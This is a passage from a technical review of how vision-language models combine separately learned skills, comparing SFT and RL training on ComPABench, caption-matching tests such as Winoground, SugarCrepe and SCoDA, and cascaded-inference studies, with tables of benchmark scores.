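so the model improves by giving a higher probability to the exact wording it is shown.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes eight attempts at each question without being given a worked solution. A program scores them, mainly on whether the final answer is right. Training then makes attempts that score above the average of the eight more likely and those below it less likely. If all eight are wrong and score the same, the model learns nothing from that question. RL therefore depends on the model sometimes succeeding by itself, but leaves it free to find its own method.

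These are the composite scores, in percentages:

| Training on the single skills | 3B, text | 7B, text | 3B, images | 7B, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 46.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| SFT | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| RL | 93.0 | 81.2 | 17.4 | 31.2 |

On text tasks, RL on the separate skills raised composite accuracy by 35 to 44 points without any composite examples. However, the models already answered nearly half of the composite questions correctly before RL, so it may have strengthened an existing ability to combine the skills instead of creating one. SFT made the models nearly perfect on each skill alone but almost eliminated their ability to combine them.

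With images, the 7B model reached 74.6% on shape area and 83.2% on grid position after RL. The product of these scores gives a baseline of 62.1%, but the model scored half that on the composite task. Even if its errors on the two skills never fell on the same questions, it should have scored 57.8%. With 500 questions, chance could account for only about 4 points of the difference.

If anything, the composite should have been easier than its parts imply. It requires the areas of only two shapes, while the shape-area task may require six. It also doesn't require the model to give the nearest shape's cell. This may be why the 3B model scored higher on the text composites (93.0%) than on grid position in text (82%).

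However, the model had not trained on pictures that looked like the composite ones, which had to show both a grid and measurements and were up to 1,000 pixels wide instead of 512. It could usually combine the same two skills when the facts came as text, so much of the shortfall may come from the difficulty of reading a busier picture. Li and colleagues could check this by asking the single-skill questions about the composite pictures.

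Skills learned in text also helped little with images. After SFT on text alone, the 7B model scored 99.8% on grid position in text but 4.2% on the same task with images. After RL on text, it scored 5.2% with images. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports a similar problem with single objects. A vision network and a language model may each have learned what a zebra is, but the VLM built from them fails to detect zebras if its training on paired images and text had none. In ComPABench, text training still helped when training on images followed. It raised the 3B model's score on grid position after RL from 49.6% to 64.4%.

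### Have the fine-tuned models fixed on a template?

One objection to the SFT result is that the model may still be able to combine the skills but has learned to answer in only two ways, because every training solution ended with either a total area or a grid cell. When given a composite question, it may do just one of the tasks it practised.

Li and colleagues ran another set of tests that help to check this. They kept the same kinds of picture and changed what the questions asked for:

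| Changed task (images) | 3B, SFT | 7B, SFT | 3B, RL | 7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest area instead of total | 1.8 | 1.4 | 95.8 | 95.0 |
| Farthest shape instead of nearest | 74.2 | 27.8 | 44.0 | 83.8 |
| Composite: the area of the larger of the target and the farthest shape | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 40.4 |

Finding the largest area requires no new visual skill, since a model that can add up the areas must already have worked out each one. But a model that keeps adding them up will always be wrong, because the total is larger than any single area. That would explain the SFT models' scores of under 2%. These models failed even when a question changed the goal of a single skill, so their low composite scores are weak evidence that they can't combine skills.

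The habit varies by task. The 3B model adapted fairly well to questions about the farthest shape. The 7B model's 27.8% is less impressive than it looks, because in a picture with only two shapes, the nearest to the target is also the farthest. A model that always gave the nearest shape would get 20% if pictures with two to six shapes were equally common.

The same calculation suggests that the SFT models were not simply adding up all the areas on the composite questions. That would give the right answer whenever there were only two shapes, which was about 20% of the time, but the models scored 0.6% and 2.2% in text. They may have often answered with a grid cell, which would always be wrong. Counting the different kinds of wrong answer would show which habit caused the errors.

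Evidence from text models also suggests that the problem lies in how Li and colleagues used SFT rather than in SFT itself. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace much of SFT's apparent weakness to training on fixed instructions. When they varied the instructions and included reasoning in the solutions, SFT matched or beat RL on their tests. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that performance on other kinds of task can fall early in training and recover later, so a short run can make SFT look worse than it is. ComPABench's SFT models were trained on each example once, and each task had one aim. However, Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found that RL beat SFT on several tests of new combinations in text, where the SFT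 models had overfitted to the most common combinations in training.

The objection is much weaker for the 7B model trained with RL. It scored 95.0% and 83.8% on the changed single-skill tasks, so it was clearly following the question. Multiplying those scores gives 79.6%, but the model scored only 40.4% on the changed composite task.

Starting with SFT and then using RL didn't help either. Li and colleagues split the training steps equally between the two. The 7B model did better on the single skills than with RL alone, but scored only 1.0% on the composite task with images. They suggest that SFT had instilled habits that RL could not undo. A developer who compared these two models by their single-skill scores would have chosen the worse one for composite questions.

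### RL-Ground

Li and colleagues then made two changes to RL on the single skills. They required the model to describe the picture in words before reasoning about it, and they gave partial rewards for correct intermediate results, such as the area of one shape or the distance between two. This method, which they call RL-Ground, raised the composite score with images from 17.4% to 28.6% for the 3B model and from 31.2% to 52.8% for the 7B model, still without any composite examples in training.

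They also tested each change separately on the 7B model. The product baselines here are new calculations from their scores:

| Training (7B, images) | Shape area | Grid position | Product baseline | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 74.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 31.2 |
| RL with captions | 87.4 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 |
| RL with partial rewards | 76.0 | 85.8 | 65.2 | 39.6 |
| RL-Ground (both) | 73.8 | 88.4 | 65.2 | 52.8 |

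Training on captions alone made the model much better at shape area and slightly better at grid position, but its composite score fell by 3 points. Although a fall that small could be due to chance, the composite score showed no gain to match the 12-point rise in the product baseline.

By contrast, adding captions to partial rewards left the product baseline unchanged at 65.2% but raised the composite score by 13 points. Perhaps captions help only when training also checks the steps that follow from them, since a model that misreads a measurement in its caption will carry the mistake into those steps. Li and colleagues suggest that changing the format is not enough to encourage multi-step reasoning.

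These four models share an architecture and starting point, and all trained on the same pictures. Yet the one with the best single-skill scores did worst on the composite, and two with identical baselines ended up 13 points apart. In SPHERE and MIRAGE, single-skill scores helped to rank models that differed widely in size and general ability. Those scores are much less useful here, where the models differ only in how they learned the skills.

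RL-Ground works because a program can check every intermediate result. This is easy when a program also generated the image, but for a photograph, someone would have to supply the correct intermediate results or find another way to check the model's.

ComPABench is also a narrow test. It covers one pair of skills, both involving exact calculation, on generated diagrams, with two small models from the same family. More importantly, its training has no combined questions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues removed one pairing and left all the others, so their models had plenty of practice at combining attributes. ComPABench is more like the SCAN test in which "jump" appeared only by itself in training. A model that had practised counting with size, position with distance, and many other pairs might do much better on a new pair than these models did.

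### Does training need some combined examples?

Later studies of text models reach different conclusions on whether RL can teach a model to combine skills that it has learned only separately. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned individual functions, such as f and g, without any examples of f(g(x)). RL then helped it learn this combination and apply what it had learned in new settings.

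*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for models that learned to solve short algebra problems and then went through RL on chains of three to five of them. RL substantially improved accuracy on the longer chains if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the models could solve the separate problems.

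*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) compared training on single steps with training on combined problems. The starting model solved 4.8% of a set of unfamiliar four-step problems. RL on single steps raised this to 14.8%, and the same amount of RL on three-step problems raised it to 42.6%. Models trained only on three-step problems also did well on single steps, and much better with RL than without.

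Larger models also gain from combined practice. In *Composition-RL* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model solved 46.4% of three-part problems after RL on separate problems and 73.7% after RL on two-part ones. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58.5% and 78.4%. The three-part problems were longer than any in training, so the models had learned something about chaining problems that applied beyond the chains they had practised.

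These results suggest that VLM developers would benefit from including some composite questions in training, even if the questions can't cover every pair of skills. The results come from text alone, though, and gains on photographs may be smaller. In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026), RL raised a VLM's accuracy on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 46.8% to 51.6%. Training the model to ask itself simpler questions first added only 0.6 points. A model that learned to do this on synthetic pictures scored 2.6 points higher on photographs than the untrained model.

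The shortfall can be large in physical tasks, outside generated diagrams. *ATOM-Bench* (2026) trained robot control models on single skills, held back the tasks that combined those skills, and then tested the models on real robots. With one type of robot, the model Pi0.5 scored 83.3% on single skills but completed only 15.8% of the combined tasks. If each skill succeeded independently at 83.3%, success would fall that low only on tasks that chained about ten skills. The robots often completed some of the steps before failing. Worse starting positions may explain part of the shortfall, as with the household robot tasks.

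## Testing the same part alone and inside a full caption

Composite questions often differ from single-skill questions in their pictures, wording or answer format as well as in the number of skills they need. Caption-matching tests allow a tighter comparison. The model receives a picture with a right caption and at least one wrong one, and passes if it scores the right caption highest. The wrong captions are usually hard negatives, which differ from the right one in a single part. In an example from *CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2022), the picture shows a plant inside a yellow vase on top of a black television, and a wrong caption replaces the plant with a man.

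The parts in such captions are objects, attributes such as "yellow" and relations such as "on top of". Hua and colleagues criticise these tests for neglecting operations like counting. To reject the caption about the man, a model only needs to detect one mistake, so it doesn't have to check the vase or the television. The right baseline is therefore its accuracy on that one part, rather than the product of several accuracies used for composite questions. If a model can tell a plant from a man 90% of the time, it should still do so 90% of the time when the caption also mentions a television.

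### Winoground and ARO

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests models on 400 pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and a second caption in which the tree and the cart swap places. Four experts wrote the captions and found a photograph for each. To pass, a model must choose the right caption for both pictures and the right picture for both captions. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the time. People passed 85.5%, while the best model passed 14.5% and CLIP 8%. A model can do worse than chance if it favours one picture regardless of the caption. Most models passed none of the examples in which both pictures came from the same photo series.

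Contrastive models, which reduce the picture and the caption to one vector each, have hardly improved since. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports 8.75% for CLIP and 10.75% for the newer SigLIP 2. However, *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports 69.75% for GPT-4.1.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the scoring rule understates what models can do. Suppose a model scores the first picture 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with the other, and the second picture 0.24 with its own caption and 0.25 with the other. It fails because the second picture scores higher with the wrong caption. But the right pairing totals 0.54 and the wrong one 0.53, so the model would succeed if it had to give each picture a different caption. Under this second rule, a SigLIP model rises from 10.25% to 67% and GPT-4.1 rises to 91.4%, though chance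 also rises, to 50%. The human score of 85.5% comes from people who judged one picture and one caption at a time, so GPT-4.1's 91.4% doesn't show that it is better than people at this task.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger test called ARO, with more than 50,000 cases. For a picture of a horse eating grass, the model BLIP gave the caption "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%. CLIP matched attributes to the correct objects 62% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

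Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggested that models learn little about word order because they can do well in contrastive training without it. In a similar task, finding the picture that matches a caption, models did almost as well when the researchers shuffled the words of ordinary captions. Few captions in a large collection mention the same objects, so a list of the objects is usually enough to find the right picture. The researchers also fine-tuned CLIP with reordered captions and very similar pictures in each training batch, and the resulting model, NegCLIP, did considerably better on ARO.

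### Choosing the right caption without the picture

Some of the wrong captions in ARO make no sense, such as one saying that the grass is eating the horse, so a model can reject them without seeing the image. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) reports that a captioning model given no image scored 86.2% on ARO's relations test and over 98% on its word-order tests. CLIP, which was given the images, scored 59% on relations. A high score on ARO is therefore weak evidence of visual understanding. A low score like CLIP's is still informative, because CLIP failed to use word order even where the wrong order made no sense.

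*CREPE* has the same weakness. Its captions have between 4 and 12 parts, and models did worse as the captions grew longer, often ending up near chance. But many of its wrong captions were odd or ungrammatical, and human checkers judged only about 70% of those with swapped or negated parts to be valid. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried ten tasks from *CREPE*, ARO and a similar test. On nine of them, a program that chose captions only by plausibility or grammar beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

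SugarCrepe used ChatGPT to write wrong captions that made more sense, then selected 7,512 examples on which those two programs scored about 50%. The wrong captions replace a part, swap two parts or add one. The standard small version of CLIP got 91% right when the wrong caption replaced an object, 80% when it replaced an attribute, 69% when it replaced a relation and only 61% when it swapped two objects. People scored at least 97% on every type.

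Hsieh and colleagues also found that earlier tests had exaggerated the benefits of training on hard negatives. On older-style captions with replaced parts, this training raised CLIP's accuracy from 76% to 95%. On SugarCrepe, it raised accuracy from 81% to 88%, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same pictures was enough to reach 85%.

SugarCrepe only partly solved the problem. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) report that a model that saw only the captions scored 82.4% on it, compared with 72.9% for CLIP with the pictures. Captions with an added part are longer, which is an easy clue. The text-only model also did better after training on captions from COCO, the collection that SugarCrepe uses. Removing the clues that one or two programs can detect still leaves others that a different program can detect.

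### The same substitution in two captions

These tests check a part only inside a full caption. If a model wrongly accepts "a dark brown chair is in the living room" for a picture of a sofa, it may be unable to tell a sofa from a chair, or it may be able to tell them apart in a short caption but not in a full one. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, built a test called SCoDA to separate these explanations. It has 24,600 full captions for about 4,000 photographs, and 152,000 short captions that each check one part of a full caption.

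In the sofa example, the model makes two comparisons:

| | Right caption | Wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| Part alone | There is a sofa in the image. | There is a chair in the image. |
| Full caption | A dark brown sofa is in the living room. | A dark brown chair is in the living room. |

Both rows use the same picture and the same substitution, so if the model passes the short comparison and fails the long one, the extra words must have made the difference. Every part of the caption is tested this way. The short caption is "There is a dark brown sofa" for the colour and "The sofa is in the living room" for the relation. Only objects are therefore tested truly alone. The short caption for a relation already requires the model to connect two objects, so some of the difficulty of combining parts is counted as difficulty with the part itself.

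For a caption with N parts, the two scores are

short-caption score = (parts judged correctly in the short captions) / N

full-caption score = (parts judged correctly in the full caption) / N.

Recognition is the average short-caption score over all captions. The integration gap is the share of recognition that disappears in the full captions:

integration gap = 1 − (average full-caption score / recognition).

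If a model judges 80% of the parts correctly when they are shown alone and 76% when they are in full captions, its accuracy falls by 4 points and its gap is 1 − 76/80 = 5%. The gap is negative if the model is more accurate with full captions.

Gandhi and colleagues removed examples until three text-only models scored close to 50% on both the short and the long captions. People got 93.8% of the short comparisons right and 94.1% of the long ones, so the longer captions were no harder for them.

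### Results for 15 models

The full-caption scores in this table are new calculations from the published recognition scores and gaps. All figures are percentages:

| | SugarCrepe | Recognition | Full captions | Integration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 81.0 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 2.28 |
| NegCLIP | 85.0 | 72.8 | 70.6 | 3.02 |
| CE-CLIP | 87.0 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 3.72 |
| FSC-CLIP | 85.7 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 1.14 |
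| CLIC | 84.0 | 70.8 | 71.3 | −0.75 |
| CLIP-CAE | 82.7 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 0.60 |
| MACCO | 84.7 | 70.8 | 70.5 | 0.43 |
| Long-CLIP | 84.8 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 1.60 |
| PE-CLIP | 88.2 | 75.7 | 76.5 | −1.02 |
| SigLIP 2 | 84.4 | 74.2 | 72.1 | 2.86 |
| BLIP | 92.9 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 94.7 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.5 (2B) | 94.3 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 1.55 |
| InternVL3.5 (8B) | 93.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 1.71 |
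| Gemma 3 (12B) | 91.3 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 1.75 |

The six models from NegCLIP to MACCO are versions of CLIP fine-tuned to handle combinations better. CE-CLIP gained the most on SugarCrepe, about six points, but its integration gap was 3.72%, compared with 2.28% for CLIP. The gap widened because CE-CLIP improved more on single parts (3 points) than on full captions (about 2 points).

SugarCrepe scores were still a poor guide to which of the six models would do best on SCoDA's full captions. CE-CLIP came first on SugarCrepe and last on full captions, though almost level with FSC-CLIP. CLIP-CAE came last on SugarCrepe and first on full captions. The differences on full captions are small, with less than 2 points between first and last.

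Familiar pictures may explain part of CE-CLIP's gain. *Contrasting Intra-Modal and Ranking Cross-Modal Hard Negatives* (2023) describes fine-tuning the model on COCO, which SugarCrepe also uses, while SCoDA uses Visual Genome. The SugarCrepe scores in the table also probably leave out the swapped captions, the hardest type. CLIP's 81.0% and NegCLIP's 85.0% almost exactly match what Hsieh and colleagues reported for only the captions with replaced parts.

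Training on hard negatives doesn't always widen the gap. FSC-CLIP was trained on them too, and its gap is half the size of CLIP's. CLIC was trained on both hard negatives and correct captions with different wording, and it does slightly better on full captions than on single parts.

The last four models in the table are generative VLMs, the kind that most benchmarks with composite questions test. Gandhi and colleagues asked them whether the picture showed what the caption described, and compared the probabilities of "yes". These models recognised far more parts than CLIP, and lost only 0.2 to 1.5 points in full captions. Qwen3-VL's loss is too small to distinguish from zero. As captions grew from 4 to 12 parts, the gap stayed roughly the same for the generative models but widened for most contrastive models.

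The formula understates all these gaps because a model that guesses gets half of the comparisons right in either kind of caption. With the earlier correction for guessing, CLIP can judge 39% of the parts alone and about 36% in full captions, a relative loss of 8% instead of 2.28%. CE-CLIP's loss becomes 12%. The corrected losses for the generative models are still small, between 0.4% and about 4%.

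### More parts of the same type

Gandhi and colleagues then examined which additions to a caption do the most harm. They wrote 82,200 questions that each offer one right caption and four wrong ones, so guessing gets 20%. All four wrong captions change the same type of part. For each type they fitted the equation

accuracy = α + β₁ × objects + β₂ × attributes + β₃ × relations,

where each β is the change in accuracy when the caption has one more part of that type. These are the estimates, in percentage points, for captions that contain all three types:

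| Model | Wrong captions change | One more object | One more attribute | One more relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | objects | −3.3 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| CLIP | attributes | −1.2 | −4.8 | +0.8 |
| CLIP | relations | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | objects | −1.6 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | attributes | +0.4 | −5.4 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | relations | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

Adding three attributes to a caption would lower Qwen3-VL's accuracy on attributes by about 16 points, but adding three objects would hardly affect it. In all 15 models, accuracy on objects and attributes fell as the caption gained more parts of the same type, while parts of other types did little harm and sometimes helped. The results for relations are less consistent, and in some models extra objects lowered accuracy on relations more than extra relations did.

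One explanation is interference, in which a model confuses the brown of the sofa with the white of the chandelier. Alghisi and colleagues found something similar with shapes, where distractors that looked more like the target harmed counting more. There is also some support from CLIP's text encoder, where adding an attribute to a caption reduces the distance between the vectors for the right caption and for one with a wrong attribute by about 10%, compared with 6% for adding an object.

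But multiplication could produce much of the pattern without any interference. If a caption has one attribute, all four wrong captions must change that attribute, so a model that is sure of it can reject all four. If the caption has four attributes, each wrong caption may change a different one, and the model has to be right about all of them. With 95% accuracy on each and independent errors, it would succeed

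0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of the time, a loss of about 4.5 points per added attribute. That is close to the losses in the table. Extra objects wouldn't matter, because no wrong caption changes them. The researchers could test this by having all four wrong captions change the same attribute, however many the caption contains.

### What the small gaps mean for composite questions

The composition gaps in earlier sections, measured against the product baseline, are much larger, averaging 7 points on MIRAGE and reaching 31 for one model on ComPABench's images. Since the generative models' losses on SCoDA were small, the mere presence of other objects and descriptions in a question is unlikely to cause gaps of that size. More probable causes are things that composite questions require and captions don't, such as getting several judgements right together or applying one operation to the result of another. For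 example, a model counting the apples to the left of a box must use its judgements of position to decide which apples to count, but it can reject the chair without using the living room.

SCoDA also scores each part separately. A model that judges 90% of the parts correctly scores 90% on captions of any length, but if its errors are independent, it gets every part of a ten-part caption right only 35% of the time. Composite questions measure something closer to this whole-caption accuracy, which can be low even when the integration gap is small.

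The generative models might also lose more if the wrong captions were harder to reject. In *ConMe*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V write wrong answers about details that other models had missed in SugarCrepe's pictures. Seven generative models averaged 88.6% on SugarCrepe but 65.3% on the new questions. This exaggerates the drop for four of the models, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of those four got wrong, but the other three also lost 11 to 15 points.

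Finally, an average can hide failures when gains elsewhere offset them. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 comparisons right with the part alone and 68 right in the full captions. It may have got two of the original 70 wrong, or it may have got 20 of them wrong and 18 others right, because the full caption helped or it guessed correctly. The integration gap is 2.9% in both cases, but the share of comparisons that the model got right alone and wrong in the full caption is 3% of the original 70 in one case and 29% in the other. Gandhi and colleagues report only the averages, though they could calculate this share directly because SCoDA pairs every comparison. Press and colleagues did so for questions about two facts.

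## Splitting a composite question into steps

Another way to test whether a model combines its skills well is to combine them for it, a procedure called cascaded inference. For example, to find out how many apples are to the left of a box, a tester first asks the model to list every apple and which side of the box it is on. The tester then gives the list back to the same model, without the picture, and asks how many of the apples are on the left. If the model does better this way than when asked the composite question directly, it seems to have had both skills without making full use of them.

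Ontalvilla and colleagues compared three conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | the picture and the whole question | use both skills and join them |
| Cascaded | the picture, then its own written result | use both skills, which the tester joins |
| Oracle | the correct written result of the first step | use the second skill only |

A low oracle score points to a weakness in the second skill. If accuracy drops from oracle to cascaded, the model misread the picture or described it badly. If it drops again from cascaded to direct, the likely cause is the joining. Ontalvilla and colleagues call this last drop the "cross-modality skill composition gap", because the first skill works on images and the second on text. The total loss is the sum of the two drops:

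oracle − direct = (oracle − cascaded) + (cascaded − direct).

Unlike the product baseline, the cascaded score does not require errors in the two skills to be independent. If a crowded picture causes errors in both skills, it also causes them in the cascade.

They tested seven open models, whose training is documented.

### Problems written in an image

The first task used written problems in maths, science and general knowledge, rendered as images. The model had to read each problem and solve it. These are averages over five sets of problems, in percentages, with the gap in percentage points:

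| | Direct | Cascaded | Oracle | Composition gap (cascaded − direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B | 18.93 | 41.12 | 47.86 | 22.19 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.40 | 74.46 | 76.98 | 19.06 |
| LLaVA 1.6-Mistral-7B | 29.12 | 45.67 | 54.31 | 16.55 |
| Molmo-7B | 53.07 | 61.83 | 66.25 | 8.76 |
| Molmo-72B | 75.44 | 80.88 | 86.20 | 5.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.65 | 80.10 | 81.42 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89.45 | 89.84 | 91.48 | 0.39 |

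The largest gap comes from LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B, which could do both steps fairly well on easy problems. On simple science questions with four options, it scored 28.8% directly, little better than guessing, but 72.6% when given its own transcriptions, which had about one word in ten wrong. On competition maths, it did slightly worse with two calls because its transcriptions had more word errors than the original problems had words.

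Qwen2.5-VL-72B's direct score is 2 points below its oracle score, and reading errors in the first step account for 1.6 of those points. The Molmo and Qwen models had trained on similar images, which may be why their gaps are small.

### Counting objects

For counting, the model first listed the position of every object of a given kind, then counted the entries. The researchers made a test from COCO photographs, whose labels supply the correct list. In this table the products are new calculations, and all figures are percentages:

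| | Finding the objects | Counting a correct list (oracle) | Product | Cascaded | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 46.8 | 38.1 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 56.6 |
| Molmo-72B | 65.9 | 79.7 | 52.5 | 53.3 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.7 | 99.5 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.8 | 99.9 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 65.2 |

Both Qwen models gained 4 to 5 points from the cascade, but Molmo-7B lost 40. The cascade requires counting the entries in a list, which Molmo-7B does badly even when the list is correct.

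Molmo-7B's result doesn't show that it combines these two skills well. Combining them perfectly would give it at most 38%, the lower of its two single-skill scores, but it scored 56.6%. It must therefore count some other way when working directly from a photograph. Ontalvilla and colleagues think its developers may have trained it on this task. A cascade that beats the direct score is evidence of poor combining, but one that does worse may only show that the tester chose steps that don't suit the model.

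The products are within 3 points of the cascaded scores, so multiplication predicts accuracy well here when the tester makes the model take the two steps. It badly underestimates Molmo-7B's direct score, which is more than three times the product.

The main results leave out the LLaVA and Llama models because their developers had not trained them to detect objects. But in a separate test on the same photographs, both LLaVA models gained about 10 points from the cascade, while Llama 3.2 fell from 60.0% to 29.5%. Developers' descriptions of training are evidently an imperfect guide to a model's skills.

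### Card games

The third task has two games. In one, the picture shows four playing cards in ascending order, and the model identifies where a new card belongs. In the other, the model adds up the values of four cards under special rules, such as counting red cards double and adding 5 for each spade.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the sorting game is the study's clearest case of a model combining skills poorly. It identified every card correctly. It scored 75.0% when given the correct cards in writing and 74.4% when given its own list, but only 57.6% when it answered directly. Perception accounted for almost none of the lost accuracy, weak sorting for 25 points, and difficulty combining the two apparently for another 17.

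On the adding game, the same model scored 52.6%, 52.8% and 51.8% in the same three conditions, so its gap nearly vanished. The prompts may partly explain this. The adding prompt included a worked example that lists the cards before adding them up, which might have led the model to do the same, while the sorting prompt had no example. That can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3.2 had the same example and still scored 33 points lower when asked directly than with two calls.

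Ontalvilla and colleagues suggest that combining skills was harder here because the games were new to the models. They name three models whose gaps had been smaller on written problems, but only one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a clearly larger average gap on cards.

### Who chooses the steps

In a cascade, the tester decides what the model should extract and what it should do with the result. A model that fails the direct question may be able to carry out a plan that it cannot produce itself. To check this, Ontalvilla and colleagues used a form of chain-of-thought prompting that puts the plan into a single prompt, such as one telling the model to identify the cards first and then sort them.

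On the sorting game, the plan raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 57.6% to 67.9%, about 60% of the way to its cascaded score, so the lack of a plan seems to account for much of this gap but not all of it. Across all the tasks each model was given, the plan closed 69% of the average gap for one LLaVA model, 86% for the other, about a third for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and only 5% for Llama 3.2. The researchers read a sample of the responses and found that models usually followed the plan when they had one and used a different strategy when they didn't.

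A model can also write its own plan. In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, a model trained to ask itself simpler questions first was tested on 500 questions. It corrected 69 of the untrained model's errors but got 42 questions wrong that the untrained model had got right. Most of the net gain came from reinforcement learning in general. The sub-questions seemed to help with counting but to hurt accuracy on simple questions about colour or position, where each extra step was another chance to make a mistake. Some sub-questions only reworded the original question.

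Ontalvilla and colleagues then tried training Llama 3.2 to combine the skills. They had it solve the text version of each problem, then fine-tuned it to produce the same solutions from an image of the problem. On school maths, its direct score rose only from 63.6% to 66.9%, far below its cascaded score of 81.1%. The gains were much larger on the card tasks, from 44.6% to 63.3% for sorting and from 11.3% to 71.9% for adding.

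The card scores are now higher than the model's original oracle scores, 59.6% and 62.1%. Better joining alone can't explain this, because the oracle condition removes the need to join anything. The training must also have improved the sorting and adding, or at least taught the model to present its answers in the right form.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Training on the adding game raised the sorting score to 60.6%, slightly above the cascaded score, although the researchers write that only training on the same game exceeded it. Training on sorting raised the adding score by 3 points, and training on counting lowered it by 10.

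### Extra computation

Two calls usually produce more text than one, so part of the apparent failure to combine skills may come from too little written reasoning in the single call.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found strong evidence that splitting the task helps with problems rendered as images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.7% on school maths when it answered from the image, 56.9% when told to transcribe the problem first, and 94.8% when it transcribed and solved the problem in two separate calls. The model could read and solve the problems, but it wrote hardly any working when given an image. Its responses averaged 32 characters for images and 617 for typed problems.

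Sun and colleagues then trained the model on its own correct text solutions, paired with the images. The trained model scored 92.7% in a single call, so almost the whole gap disappeared once it had learned to write out its working. The same method did little for Llama 3.2 on school maths, though Ontalvilla and colleagues also kept wrong solutions in the training data. That difference probably mattered little, since keeping them lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by less than 2 points.

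Splitting a problem into two calls doesn't always help. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 96.5% with one call to 68.2% with two on the same problems. Pixtral-12B scored 55.1% with its own transcription but 3.8% when the researchers typed in the original text. A transcription can't contain more information about the problem than the original, so something else must have changed, perhaps how much working the prompts led the model to write. When a model scores much higher with its own transcription (the cascaded condition) than with the original text (the oracle condition), this suggests that the two conditions are not comparable.

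Ontalvilla and colleagues reduced this problem by asking for reasoning in all three conditions, but the counting prompts they published don't include that request. They also didn't match the amount of text that models wrote across the conditions.

In *Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Webb and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about objects placed in the four corners of pictures. On the simplest location tasks, it scored 44.3% when given the pictures, 73.0% when given its own captions instead and 99.3% when given correct captions instead. In a control condition, it received both its own captions and the pictures, and scored only about 54.5%. The model had generated captions in this condition too, so the extra computation can't explain the whole rise from 44.3% to 73.0%. The pictures seem to have interfered with its use of the captions, which supports the researchers' view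 that it has trouble integrating visual information.

Reasoning prompts also do little to reduce the accuracy lost when pictures replace words in a question. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in exam questions with pictures of the same things, and all 42 models tested did worse. The average drop was 10.1 points for models trained to reason and 25.5 for the others. Telling a model to think step by step raised scores on both the original and altered questions, but it widened the drop for one Qwen3-VL model and narrowed it for another. Keeping the words and adding blank white pictures changed accuracy by at most 1 point, so longer inputs did not cause the drop. Pictures of the written words lowered accuracy much less than pictures of the things themselves, so recognising the things was probably a larger problem than combining pictures with text.

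*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) attributes more of the problem to integration. Its models could transcribe passages from images almost perfectly but still used them differently from typed passages. They may also have written less working for images, as Qwen3-VL-8B did, which would be worth checking.

### Details lost in writing

Cascades can also underestimate a composition gap, because the second call receives only the first call's text output. This is less of a problem for four playing cards, which a list can describe without losing relevant information, than for a geometric diagram, which is much harder to put into words.

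Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, had Qwen3-VL-8B solve geometry problems with chain of thought. It scored 72.5% from the diagram, 60.3% from its own description of the diagram and 75.9% from a text version written by people. Its composition gap would be minus 12 points by the formula used for the other tasks. This doesn't show that the model joins the two skills perfectly, because using the description may have lost it more points than poor joining did, and a cascade doesn't measure the two losses separately.

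Extra computation therefore tends to make the composition gap look larger, while lost details make it look smaller. Lost details probably had little effect in Ontalvilla and colleagues' sorting game, since the cascaded and oracle scores were almost equal, but extra computation could still have made the gap look larger.

### Supplying the correct intermediate answer

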